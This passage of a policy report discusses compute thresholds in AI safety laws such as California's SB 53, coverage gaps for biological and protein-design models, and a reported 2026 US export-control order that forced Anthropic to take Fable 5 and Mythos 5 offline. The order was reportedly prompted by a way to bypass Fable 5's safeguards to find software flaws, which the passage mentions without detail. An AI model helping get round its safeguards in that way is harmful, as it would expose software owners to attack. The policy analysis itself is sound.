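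California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the law's thresholds could miss some risks. It wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but said that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks that need another law. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions.

A law that covers only the most advanced models applies to the first company to build a dangerous capability, but it may miss a group that reproduces the capability some months later with less computing power. The record so far suggests that such reproduction is the more common problem. This gap in coverage is widest in biology, where models need far less computing power than leading language models. Protein-design tools are also unlikely to meet the laws' definition of a general-purpose model, so lowering the computing threshold alone would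 probably not cover them.

One option is a separate computing threshold for biological models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government if they trained a model mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The biological threshold would have covered Evo 2, whose developers voluntarily filtered its training data, but not the protein-design tool RFdiffusion, which needed far less computing.

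A law would need a very low compute threshold to cover RFdiffusion, and that threshold would also cover many harmless models. Even among the advanced biological tools in the Global Risk Index, about half needed no immediate action, and the share among ordinary tools is presumably much higher. The burden would fall on laboratories that share a few processors and have no compliance staff. Some would probably stop publishing useful models, and regulators would have to find the few important reports among thousands of trivial ones.

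A law could instead use a model's capabilities or training data, rather than compute, to determine whether it applies. The Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would single out models trained on data from experiments with dangerous viruses and leave most biological data unrestricted. Capability is the more relevant measure, but a developer must build and test a model before knowing whether the rule applies. A developer can calculate compute in advance, and SB 53 requires the department that reviews its thresholds to take that kind of certainty into account.

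The European Commission can declare that a model below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations poses systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. This power could extend the rules to an unusually capable small language model, but probably not to a protein model. For biology, a data rule combined with funding conditions seems more promising than any single compute threshold, because it would burden fewer laboratories and could apply before training begins.

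### The order against Fable 5

A government can also stop a particular model without waiting for a general law. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) added that it covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees.

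The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its other models stayed available.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

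The order took both models offline within hours, faster than any of the laws described above could have, and it did not depend on a compute threshold. If the bypass was as serious as the government feared, that speed was valuable.

But restricting access by nationality did not match the danger. An American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one, and the order would have left Americans with access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. It also cut off the vetted organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence. And it worked only because Anthropic is an American company that kept the weights on its own servers. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in the same month, and the US government could not have recalled that model with an order.

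Orders like this could widen the caution gap if governments use them often, because they most affect closed models from companies that governments can easily reach, and those companies tend to be more careful. A company that expects to lose three weeks of sales after someone finds a flaw may also become less willing to discuss its model's weaknesses. If the criteria were public and applied to every developer, a company could at least predict what would trigger an order and fix the problem first.

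Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes it as supporting a statutory process for this that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model comes closest to such a process, since the AI Act sets out when the Commission may use that power and lets the developer challenge the decision in court. The three US state laws give their regulators no comparable power.
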